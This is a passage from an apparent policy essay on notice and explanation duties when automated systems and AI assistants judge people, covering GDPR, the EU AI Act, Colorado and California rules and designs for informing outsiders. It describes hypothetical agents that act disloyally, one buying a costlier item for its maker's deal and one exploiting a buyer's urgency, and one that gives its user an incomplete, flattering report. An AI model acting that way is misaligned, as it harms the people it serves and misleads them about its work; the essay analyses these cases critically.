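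Poland's data protection authority took a strict view of this exception in 2019. Bisnode, a business information company, had copied the details of millions of sole traders from public registers. It notified the roughly 90,000 whose email addresses it had and put a notice on its website for the rest, arguing that letters to more than six million people would cost too much. The authority fined it about €220,000. About 13% of the people Bisnode emailed, more than 12,000, objected to its use of their data, which suggests that many of the others would have objected too if they had known. A Warsaw court later upheld the duty to notify traders still in business, but set aside the fine and the part of the authority's order about those who had closed.

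Dana's owner has a much weaker excuse than Bisnode for not notifying her, because her email address is on the application. A company that collects pages about millions of strangers to build a search tool may be unable to contact them all. But when somebody uses the tool to judge one applicant, notifying that applicant takes only one message. The exception is harder to apply when the person being judged hasn't applied for anything. If a recruiter's software rates 50,000 people from their online profiles for a job none of them has heard of, most would probably ignore a message about it. The recruiter could notify the 200 people she might approach and delete the other ratings.

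For fraud checks, the relevant exception is the one for notice that would impair the purpose of the processing. The words "in so far as" suggest that the exception applies only while notice would have that effect. After that, the controller would have to give the deferred notice.

### What an explanation must contain

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still contest it, give their side and have a human step in. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

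When Article 22 applies, the three notice and access articles also require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the likely consequences. For years it was unclear what "meaningful information" meant, so a company could publish a paragraph about "a range of factors" or hand over a formula that customers could not follow.

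The CJEU gave an answer in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated credit assessment, had judged CK not creditworthy enough. CK asked for an explanation of the assessment, and the dispute over what Dun & Bradstreet had to provide went through several Austrian authorities and courts.

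The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

This could solve a problem with the reasons American lenders give for refusing credit. A lender can truthfully name two factors and leave the applicant believing that each counts against her separately. From a European-style explanation, she could learn that she would have got the loan if she had kept either her old job or her old flat. Dana could learn that she would have passed without the eviction record, and then show that the record wasn't hers. But a company can choose an unhelpful variation, such as "You would have passed with an income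 of €200,000," which may be true but would hide a false eviction record.

Like SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. National law can't rule out access in advance for all trade secrets. This arrangement is good for CK, but nobody checks the secret until someone brings a complaint.

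CK also had to know about the assessment before asking about it. Strictly, the fuller duty to explain applies only to decisions under Article 22, so a company can try to avoid it by putting a human at the end of the process. The SCHUFA ruling limits this tactic, because a score can itself be the decision when the human draws strongly on it.

### The AI Act

Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that are on the Act's list of high-risk uses and make decisions about people or assist in making them, so the decisions need not be fully automated. "Deployers", meaning organisations that use such a system, must inform those people that they are subject to it. The article does not specify the exact timing or wording. According to the preamble, the notice should cover the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

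Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision about her and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and she thinks they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides this right, as the GDPR does for fully automated decisions.

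The high-risk list includes hiring, the management of workers, education, credit scoring, life and health insurance, public benefits and policing. For police systems, the Act refers to the separate EU rules on police data. The entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The list doesn't include private renting, so neither article would cover Dana's application for a flat, even if the landlord were a company with 10,000 flats.

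She can't use them for the hotel job yet either. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 86 is in a later chapter of the Act than Article 26, but it depends on the same classification of systems, so an applicant would have trouble using it any earlier. Once the duties apply, anyone can complain to the national authorities, which can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26.

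The July amendment did not change the GDPR's notice duties, but a separate proposal the European Commission published in November 2025 would change some of them. A business that does little with personal data could leave out more of the Article 13 notice if its customers probably know the contents already, but not if it makes fully automated decisions about them. The proposal would also rewrite Article 22, so that a fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even when a human could have made it. That would settle a long-running dispute in lenders' favour and make such decisions easier to justify, but the people affected would still have a right to an explanation.

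### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI decisions, but it never took effect. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled it out as "excessive State regulation" (Holland & Knight, 2026). In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side (Holland & Knight, 2026). xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April (National Law Review).

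Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it drops the old law's duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and detailed consumer disclosures. The duty of care concerned discrimination, so removing that duty eliminated the main target of xAI's lawsuit, and the National Law Review thinks many of the company's claims are now moot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the lawsuit could still delay the new law. The attorney general nonetheless adopted the detailed rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* by the recruitment writer Staney (2026). The law and the rules take effect on 1 January 2027.

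The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to automated decision-making technology, which it defines as technology that uses personal data to produce scores, recommendations or other output that helps someone make a decision about a person. If the output "materially influences" the decision, the person or business using the technology has three duties:

1. **Before using it**, the business must give clear notice that it used or will use such technology. A prominent link or sign near the place where people apply is enough.
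2. **Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone**, it must describe the decision and the technology's part in it in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to ask for more, including the system's name and developer and the sources of the data.
3. **If the person asks**, it must tell her how to see and correct her data, and have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

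The second duty covers both refusals and much worse terms, such as a deposit so high that the applicant can't take the flat. The law applies to housing, employment, education, lending and other financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the law has no size threshold and covers nonprofits. An owner who rents out one flat in Denver could therefore owe Dana both notices.

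The law might not apply to the owner if he used an ordinary chatbot. It excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language, but only if nobody marketed, configured or "intended" it for use in a consequential decision and its acceptable use policy forbids such use. The owner did intend to choose a tenant with it, so a court could easily decide that the exclusion doesn't apply. If the court considered only the vendor's intentions, however, the owner would escape the law because the vendor's policy forbade what he did.

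He might also say that he asked only for a summary. The law excludes tools that summarise or organise information for a human to review, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or "other inference" that influences the decision. A summary of Dana's application that included "2021: eviction" would have no rating, but it would still contain the assistant's mistaken conclusion that the eviction was hers, which caused all the harm. The August draft of the rules defined an inference as an opinion, a characterisation or a "non-objective conclusion". A false match between two names looks like a fact, so the owner could argue that it falls outside that definition. It would be better to count as an inference any claim that a record belongs to a particular person.

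### Exceptions, contents and enforcement in Colorado

Colorado's law has many exceptions. Advertising is exempt, so an employer can choose who sees a job advertisement without telling anyone. Most health care providers have to give patients only a general notice, except for decisions about jobs and financial assistance. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as complying. Lenders needn't send a second letter if their federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. A business can withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the person it has done so. This is less than the CJEU requires, because nobody independent reviews the secret.

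The law also excludes fraud prevention, money laundering controls and cybersecurity, without requiring even a deferred notice once a check is over.

Colorado's statute requires a description of the decision and of the technology's role, but it doesn't expressly require reasons. It leaves the details to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft published in August, would require businesses to give the "principal reason(s)" for the outcome. As in federal credit law, a reference to internal policies would not be enough. If the reason was an inference or a score, the business would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant pays a double deposit because software scored her 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. The landlord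 has to tell her the score and say that it came from her rental history and credit score.

Businesses objected to several of these details. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to a revised draft of 6 October that required businesses to name their data sources, including particular courts and data brokers. The Chamber wanted categories such as "public records" to be enough, because a large company may not be able to trace every item through its suppliers. This objection is fair for data that comes from a supplier's own suppliers. But if Dana learned only that the owner had used public records, she would have thousands of courts and agencies to search, whereas the name of one county court would let her find the eviction directly.

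The Chamber also objected to giving people their own scores on request, arguing that customers could use the scores to infer how a model works. But an applicant with only one score would learn very little about the model.

Under the statute, Dana can correct the eviction record but not the rating, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She would also need the human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not "default to the system output". But the owner only has to reconsider her as far as is commercially reasonable, and he can say that he has already let the flat.

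A person can't sue a business under this law for ignoring her. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must first give the business 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week. The attorney general can assign existing staff to help, but New York City's experience with complaints suggests that someone has to look for missing notices, which takes more time than that.

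### When an output "materially influences" a decision

Under Colorado's statute, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of this definition in August.

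Under the first reading, a factor was negligible only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so it could count even if other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor was negligible if it was not "substantial", and it might be negligible if independent factors played a "significantly larger role". An employer that gives software a weight of 15%, interviews 60% and a skills test 25% would owe notice under the first reading but probably not under the second. A 15% weight can easily decide who gets a job when the candidates are close. The October draft adopted the second reading, which the Chamber supported.

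Either reading would leave a smaller gap than New York City's rules, which can exempt software from the notice requirement even when it carries 40% of the weight in a decision. A factor with that much weight is surely substantial.

Both August versions also presumed material influence when the output was about the person, the decision-maker saw it (or it limited what she saw), and the decision agreed with it. The business could rebut the presumption by showing that the output hardly mattered. Under the second version, it could point to a decision-maker who understood the subject, had the authority to decide and had independently studied substantial other information that supported the same result. The October draft and the adopted rules kept the presumption. In Staney's summary, written for people who run hiring, the state assumes that the score mattered if the recruiter saw it. He thinks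 many employers have never written down what their human review consists of.

Crenshaw objected that the test of agreement "conflates correlation with causation". Suppose the software recommends rejecting 80% of applicants, and a recruiter who ignores it also rejects 80%. If her decisions are unrelated to its recommendations, the software will still have recommended rejecting 80% of the people she turned down. The presumption would cover all of those decisions even though the software influenced none of them.

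That is a weakness in agreement as evidence, but it doesn't show that the presumption is unfair. Somebody has to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and a rejected applicant can't. The employer can keep notes, record how long recruiters spend on each file and ask them for their reasons. Sending an unnecessary notice is also a fairly minor mistake. Consumer groups thought the drafts were too weak. Kara Williams of EPIC testified in October that many of the rules would let businesses "continue to avoid responsibility".

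### California's privacy rules

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also apply from 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law, so they cover only businesses that meet one of its thresholds. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business is covered if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or makes more than half of its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The hotel chain is therefore covered, but an owner with one flat is almost certainly exempt.

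The rules apply when a system "substantially replaces" human decision-making about whether to provide or deny someone housing, a job, education, health care or financial services. The business must notify the person before or when it collects the information it plans to use. The notice must describe the kinds of data that affect the output, how the business uses the output, what part a human plays, and how the person can opt out or ask for more information. It must also explain how the business would make the decision if she opted out, and state that the business can't retaliate against her.

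This use notice is much fuller than Colorado's, and people can act on it. An applicant who knows that software misreads her unusual career can ask for another method before it scores her. A business needn't offer that choice if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It also needn't offer an opt-out for software that it uses solely to assess whether someone can do a job or a course, if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Businesses will claim that many hiring tools meet these conditions, and an applicant has no easy way to check.

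California requires less after the decision. A person who asks can find out how the system processed her information, what output it produced and how the business used it. Under these rules, a business that decides against her doesn't have to tell her any of this unless she asks, so she has to remember the earlier notice and make the request. The state's privacy agency and its attorney general can enforce the rules. Individuals can't sue over a missing notice, because the privacy law lets them sue only over certain data breaches.

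### The recruiter's two minutes

How these laws would treat Dana's hotel application depends on what the recruiter did. The recruiter might have seen a score of 41 out of 100 and skimmed the application for something to confirm it. Or she might have noticed that Dana couldn't work nights, which the job required, and rejected her for that.

| Law | If the recruiter mostly followed the score | If she reached her own view |
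|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The ordinary data notice, an explanation of the logic, and a right to contest the decision | The ordinary data notice, and a copy of the score if Dana asks |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Notice that the system is used on her, and an explanation if she asks | The same notice, and possibly an explanation |
| Colorado | A use notice, and a disclosure within 30 days | The same, unless the hotel can show that the score was a negligible factor |
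| California | A detailed use notice, and information if she asks | Nothing under these rules |

European regulators' guidelines say that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, so a token check doesn't take a decision outside Article 22. The SCHUFA ruling supports this reading. Even if Article 22 doesn't apply, Dana can ask for the score because it is her personal data.

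California's test resembles the European guidelines. The recruiter must know how to interpret the score, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to decide differently. If she meets all three requirements, the rules treat the software as if it hadn't judged Dana. But a low score can still sway a careful recruiter. She may read the same gap in employment as a sign of unreliability after seeing a score of 41, and think nothing of it after seeing 85. That would count as reliance under the four conditions for a consequential judgment.

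Of these laws, the AI Act's notice duty fits that idea of reliance best, because it covers systems that only assist. It is also easier for Dana to use. Under California's rules, as under New York City's, she can't tell whether a hotel that sent no notice broke the law or had a careful human decide. Under the AI Act, careful human review would not explain a missing notice. The drawback, as with Illinois's draft rules, is that nearly every large employer would have to give notice.

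One advantage of exempting careful human review is that it gives employers a reason to provide it. Colorado's first proposed standard suggested a simple way to prove that the review took place, which was for the decision-maker to record her own judgment before seeing the output. If the hotel's recruiter wrote "can't work nights, reject" before opening the score, everyone could be fairly confident that the score wasn't the reason Dana was rejected. The recruiter would also have read the application without knowing its score.

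## AI assistants that judge outsiders for their user

Most of the laws described so far put duties on whoever makes the decision about Dana. They do much less for people who are judged privately, such as a man whose date looks him up before they meet, and they rarely specify what the company behind an assistant should do for them. An assistant is software and can't owe anyone anything, but the company decides what it does when a user asks about someone else. That decision affects many people who never agreed to the company's terms.

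### Loyalty and fairness

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that her boyfriend checks her phone every night and asks whether his behaviour is controlling. The assistant replies that it is a warning sign. This is a consequential judgment about him, since she may rely on it when she decides whether to leave. Notifying him could put her in danger. Even when nobody is in danger, people need to be able to ask about a boss or a sister in confidence. Otherwise they would leave out details or stop asking.

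Dana also has a reasonable claim to fair treatment. The assistant has only the owner's side of the story, and its maker earns money from him but not from her.

Serving the user and being fair to the outsider are often compatible. A landlord who wants a reliable tenant also loses out if his assistant confuses an applicant with somebody else. The two aims conflict when being fair to the outsider means revealing something the user wants to keep private, or when the user doesn't much care whether the judgment is true. A landlord with forty applicants may find it easier to reject a few good ones by mistake than to check the assistant's judgments.

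### A lawyer, an investigator and a friend

Lawyers are the usual model of loyalty. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must keep her client's information confidential and needn't tell the other side what she thinks of it. She can't lie to the other side about anything important, and she may break a confidence to prevent a reasonably certain death or serious injury. By this standard, an assistant could keep quiet about Dana's rating but couldn't help the owner tell her he had never looked her up. But lawyers can be this one-sided partly because their opponents can have lawyers too and a judge hears both sides before deciding, whereas nobody hears Dana's side.

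A private investigator's work is closer to what the assistant did. In 1999 Liam Youens paid Docusearch, an internet investigation company, to find out where a woman named Amy Boyer worked. A subcontractor phoned Boyer and got the address by lying about who was calling. Youens drove there, shot Boyer dead and killed himself. In 2003 the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that an investigator who sells information about someone must take reasonable care not to expose that person to foreseeable risks such as stalking. Docusearch owed Boyer this duty even though she had no contract with it. The court did not discuss notifying the person being investigated, although a warning might have saved Boyer's life.

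When a user asks an AI assistant to check up on a date, most people would probably compare the assistant to a friend. Friends often give their opinions of strangers, and nobody expects them to tell the stranger, so the parity objection is most convincing here. But a sensible friend asks whether the information is about the right person. She also forgets most of the conversation within weeks, whereas the assistant may save it. If she started ranking applicants for landlords, people would expect her to behave more like an investigator.

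None of the three has to tell an outsider about an ordinary judgment, so the comparisons support honesty and care much better than they support notifying outsiders.

### Third parties in agency law

Agency law requires someone who acts on another person's behalf to act for that person's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) applies this rule to software that buys things online. Suppose a shopper asks for an item under $500, and the software finds it at $425 and $450 but buys the $450 one because the software's maker has a deal with that seller. The shopper stays within budget and never learns of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai call this disloyal. They say the same of software that passes over the cheapest record player because another seller opposes cruelty to animals, a value the software learned in training.

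An assistant that informed Dana against the owner's wishes would similarly put values he never chose ahead of his interests. Riedl and Desai conclude that agents should be loyal "except when the actions violate the law", so the assistant should notify Dana if the law requires it. If the law doesn't require notice, the maker could tell users beforehand what the assistant will disclose, since a principal can agree to limits on an agent's loyalty.

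Agency law also protects the third parties that agents deal with. Riedl and Desai's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that if the rules always favoured principals, principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody would want to deal with agents. An agent who reveals the principal is therefore not normally a party to the contract, while one who conceals the principal can be personally liable. Riedl and Desai want developers to include this kind of disclosure when they train AI agents to be honest. One of their examples is a restaurant that would accept a booking from a real customer's software but not from a bot that resells tables.

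This would tell Dana whom she was dealing with if the assistant wrote to her about a viewing, but it wouldn't reveal her rating. The restaurant can also turn down a booking it doesn't trust, whereas Dana never dealt with the assistant.

Another rule of agency law fits Dana's case better. An agent who wrongs a stranger, for instance by defaming her, is personally liable even if he was following instructions. A human letting agent who carelessly and wrongly told the owner that Dana had been evicted might be liable to her, although defamation law often protects honest mistakes in this situation. Nobody can sue the AI assistant, so any liability would have to fall on the owner or the company.

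### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to what people do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". It therefore doesn't require a woman who looks up her date for her own peace of mind to notify him, or to give him a copy of what she found if he asks.

The CJEU has kept this exemption narrow. In 2003 it denied the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, because anyone on the internet could read her web pages about her colleagues, which mentioned that one had hurt her foot. In 2014 it denied it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street.

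The closest legal parallel to an assistant's memory is a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses. Members who preached door to door took notes on the people they met without telling them. The notes included people's beliefs and family circumstances, and were meant to help with later visits. The court held that preaching to strangers goes beyond private life, so the exemption for personal activities didn't cover the notes. It also held that the religious community could be jointly responsible for the notes, even without access to them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching.

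By these standards, the woman would lose the exemption if she posted the assistant's verdict on her date to a group with thousands of members. The flat's owner in Dana's case never had it, because he lets the flat for money. An employee who uses a meeting assistant at work doesn't have it either. A parent who vets a babysitter is harder to classify, because babysitting is done in the home but is still a job.

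The exemption also doesn't protect the company that runs the assistant. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for people's personal activities. A company that is a controller has to give notice, while one that is only a "processor", which handles data on a controller's instructions, has other duties, such as security. If the company were merely a processor for an exempt user, nobody would have to notify the date.

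The Jehovah's Witnesses ruling suggests that the company could often be a controller, at least jointly. So does *Google Spain* (2014), in which the CJEU held that Google is a controller for the results of a search on someone's name, partly because those results give a structured overview of that person. An assistant goes further by deciding which records concern the same person and drawing conclusions from them. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has described itself as the controller for European consumers who use ChatGPT. A business that buys such a service for its staff is normally the controller.

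Even a company that counts as a controller could argue that notice would take disproportionate effort. It may know a user's date only as "Tom from Hinge", and identifying him in order to notify him could invade his privacy more than the user's question about him did.

The AI Act has a similar gap, because its duties on deployers don't cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also points out that agents aren't necessarily high-risk systems, and that the Act deals poorly with agents that carry personal data between someone's private and working life. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) advises makers to start by listing everything an agent does, all the data and systems it uses, and everyone it affects. The legal duties depend more on these facts than on how the software works. For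 example, an agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, while a customer service agent built in much the same way usually isn't.

Listing the people affected is practical for a product with one job, but a general assistant's users might mention anyone. The assistant's maker would have to sort requests instead, and treat "rank these applicants" differently from "is my sister annoyed with me?"

### Four designs

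The assistant could tell the outsider directly. Dana would then hear about her rating even if the landlord was lazy or unfair. But this design would expose the woman with the controlling boyfriend, and many users would switch to an assistant that kept quiet. An assistant that had confused Dana with her namesake might also notify the namesake, who would learn that a landlord she had never contacted considered her a high risk. If such messages became common, fraudsters would imitate them, with links that promised to show people their scores.

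The assistant could instead prompt the user to tell the outsider, and draft the message. The user could then choose not to send it if he had a good reason. But he may ignore the prompts, especially if one appears every time he mentions another person. The developer could make them harder to ignore by having the assistant leave a doubtful claim out of the ranking until the user has asked the outsider about it.

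A third possibility is for the person being judged to be notified by the platform that connects the two people, such as a rental site, video call service or phone network. The platform can usually reach both people, and it can word every notice the same way so that the notice reveals little about what the user asked. However, the platform has to know about the assessment, which may require monitoring what its users do with their assistants.

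Under the last option, nobody tells Dana, but the assistant checks its claims and limits what it stores. It could refuse to attribute a court record to her unless the address or date of birth matched, say which claims it couldn't confirm, and delete the rating after a month. This protects the user's privacy best and doesn't depend on his cooperation. But the assistant might need more data about Dana to confirm her identity, and deleting the rating would destroy the evidence if she later complained. When the checks fail, the outsider may never know. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, learned that ChatGPT was falsely saying he had been convicted of murdering his children only because he asked it about himself.

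Identity checks can work together with prompts to raise a finding with the applicant. Suppose 1,000 owners' assistants each find something damaging about an applicant, and 100 of these findings concern the wrong person. If the only safeguard is a prompt and 40% of owners act on it, 40 of the 100 applicants can clear their names, leaving 60 who can't. If the assistants first catch 80 of the mistakes by checking addresses and dates of birth, and 40% of owners still act on the prompt, 8 of the remaining 20 can clear their names, leaving 12 who can't.

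### Four cases

The best design depends mainly on how much a mistake would hurt the outsider and what telling them would cost the user.

| Case | What a mistake costs the outsider | What telling them costs the user | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on a date | A date, or his reputation if she repeats the claim | Embarrassment, possibly danger | Check claims and store little |
| Scam warning about a caller | A few minutes, unless the number is blocked for everyone | A real scammer learns what gave him away | Check claims; the phone network tells if it blocks the number |
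| Ranking of tenants | A home | A short message | Check claims, then prompt the user |
| Ratings of speakers in a meeting | Their standing at work | Some awkwardness | The platform tells |

Suppose a woman has a date with a man named Tom, and her assistant finds a report that someone with his name was convicted of assault. If the report is about her Tom, telling him she found it might be dangerous. If it is about another man and she cancels, Tom loses the date and never learns why. The assistant can help both of them by telling her whether the age and town match, how common the name is and what it couldn't confirm. She can then decide whether to ask him about it, meet him somewhere busy or cancel.

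Google's Scam Detection, a feature on some Pixel phones, listens to calls for signs of fraud and warns the user. Google says the analysis happens on the phone and that it stores no audio. The phone beeps at the start of the call and again during it to tell the other person the feature is on. The beeps are a rather cryptic use notice, and an honest caller won't learn from them that the phone has flagged him as a suspected fraudster. He doesn't really need to know, because the user can hang up and call the caller's bank or clinic back on its published number.

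That remedy no longer works if a phone company blocks the clinic's number for all its customers. When phone companies block calls based on such analysis, US rules require them to send a code back to the caller's network and provide a contact for complaints about mistakes. The clinic therefore gets something like an adverse action notice, although it may need a technician to interpret the code.

The case for prompting the user is clearest for the tenant ranking. Of forty applicants, perhaps three have a record, such as an eviction, that they could easily explain. The owner's assistant could draft a message to each of them asking, "We found an eviction record under your name. Was that you?" It could use the rental advertisement to tell everyone else about the ranking. Where the law requires further notice, as it will in Colorado from January 2027, the assistant could prepare that too.

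In the last case, an assistant takes notes on a video call and scores each speaker. It gives Priya 4 out of 10 for clarity, partly because it attributed some of Tom's remarks to her. She would spot the mistake at once if she saw it. Everyone is using the same platform, so it could easily show each speaker their own score. Many platforms already tell participants that an assistant is taking notes, but that doesn't tell them it is also scoring them. In the EU, the AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, so a note that Priya "sounded anxious" could be illegal even if she knew about it.

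### Other people's messages

Some note-taking apps record the computer's own sound without joining the call, so the platform doesn't detect them. Private messages raise the same problem. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) describes a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, summarise group chats and send replies. The user has to approve this, but the other people in the conversations don't. Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that if he installed the plugin, the people he messaged "will never be notified".

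OpenAI answered that the plugin runs on the user's computer by default, reads messages only when a request needs them, and doesn't index them. This limits what OpenAI collects. But a user could still ask which of her friends is least reliable, and ChatGPT could base its answer on years of their messages.

One person's message archive can involve many other people. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an AI system to imitate the lead author in the Personal Imitation Game, where a player who knows him chats with two anonymous participants and guesses which one is really him. The system drew on his archive of 434,085 messages from 2013 to 2024, which covered 4,637 conversations with 2,949 people. He had written only 38.9% of the messages, and the other 265,000 or so came from people who had not explicitly consented.

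Players mistook the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed against one of his friends, and in 7 of 20 when it competed against the author himself. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and all the rounds involved one man and his friends, so they are weak evidence of how well AI can imitate people in general. The size of the archive doesn't depend on those results, but it may not be typical either, since more than a quarter of his conversations were on Tinder. The system also only imitated the author and didn't assess the people he had written to.

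In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, only the lead author saw the raw messages. He removed names and sensitive conversations and deleted the list that linked names to codes. The team destroyed the processed data when the study ended. These precautions protected the 2,949 people, but they also meant that nobody could later use the processed archive to notify them. The researchers doubt that the household exemption would cover a project like theirs.

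They argue that messaging platforms should at least give people notice. A platform could notify the other person and let them refuse access for a particular conversation or withdraw access later. The Apple Messages plugin bypasses these controls because it reads a copy of the messages on the user's own computer.

Even if platforms could send such notices, the notices would mean little to many recipients. The author's median conversation contained five messages. Someone who exchanged five messages with him on Tinder in 2016 would probably find a notice more puzzling than useful. A close friend might care a great deal, and would care even more about what he asked the assistant.

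### What developers tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. It distinguishes Claude's principals from everyone else, but Claude should still care about the wellbeing of other people in a conversation. In a negotiation, for instance, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. It shouldn't harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf, and it should weigh people's privacy and freedom from undue surveillance.

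These rules would stop Claude from telling Dana that nobody had assessed her, but they don't require it to tell her about the assessment unprompted. For now, the constitution also rules out almost all reporting of misconduct to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment enough. If Claude shouldn't go behind a user's back over serious wrongdoing, it certainly shouldn't over a doubtful eviction record. Claude could still suggest that the owner ask Dana about the record.

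OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, which determines which one the model follows when instructions conflict. Instructions come from OpenAI, developers and users. Dana is none of these, so she has no authority to tell ChatGPT to leave her out of a search.

The Spec protects outsiders in other ways. The original version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, had a rule to "protect people's privacy", which does little against a false claim based on a public record. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addressed Dana's problem more directly. It gave sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and recommended expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects to reduce the harm.

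On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that organises the Model Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and "care" includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Dana is one of the people affected, but these general values don't settle whether ChatGPT should suggest contacting her, or what it should do if the owner says no.

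Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. Dana's case would make a good example because the owner's request is legitimate, the record is public and the harm comes from a mistake he can't see.

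### What outsiders can find out about agents

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 46 research papers and 17 other public documents about AI agents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, to see what an outsider could learn from them. They recorded how clearly each document showed particular features.

| Feature | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
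|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Only one document included a clear way to contest an action, and it was a general framework for designing AI that people can challenge, not specific to agents. Many of the others mentioned that an agent could affect customers or colleagues but didn't clearly explain what those people could do about it.

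The audit can't show how often real products lack a complaints process. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described agents in detail, so the sample isn't representative. One person did most of the coding without an independent check. Researchers writing about how well an agent books flights also have little reason to discuss complaints. Companies may have procedures they don't publish, although these are of little use to an outsider without an account with the company.

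Shi and DiFranzo propose showing an affected person only the action that involved them, the claimed basis for it, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected. An identifier would let the person refer to the right action. They don't favour giving outsiders the full record, because it could expose the user's private information. The owner's message to Dana could include a reference number and the line "eviction record, matched by name only", while the rest of his chat stayed private.

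## AI agents that judge each other's users

Dana may have an assistant too. If she sends it to deal with a seller's agent, either agent can form judgments about the other's user. Her assistant helps by receiving notices at any hour and in any number. But she is no longer in the conversation, so she can't notice when a salesman stops offering discounts.

### A van for Saturday

Suppose Dana has finally found a flat and needs a van for the move.

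1. She tells her agent to hire one for Saturday for at most $300, and mentions that she has to leave her old flat by Sunday.
2. Her agent asks a hire company's agent for a quote and passes on the deadline to make sure of the date.
3. The company's agent has instructions to get the best price it can. It infers that Dana is in a hurry and unlikely to shop around. The usual price is $180, but it quotes $230.
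4. Dana's agent gets a quote of $245 from another company, accepts the $230 and tells her, "Booked for Saturday, $70 under budget."
5. That evening the owner of the hire company looks at a list of bookings and a total.

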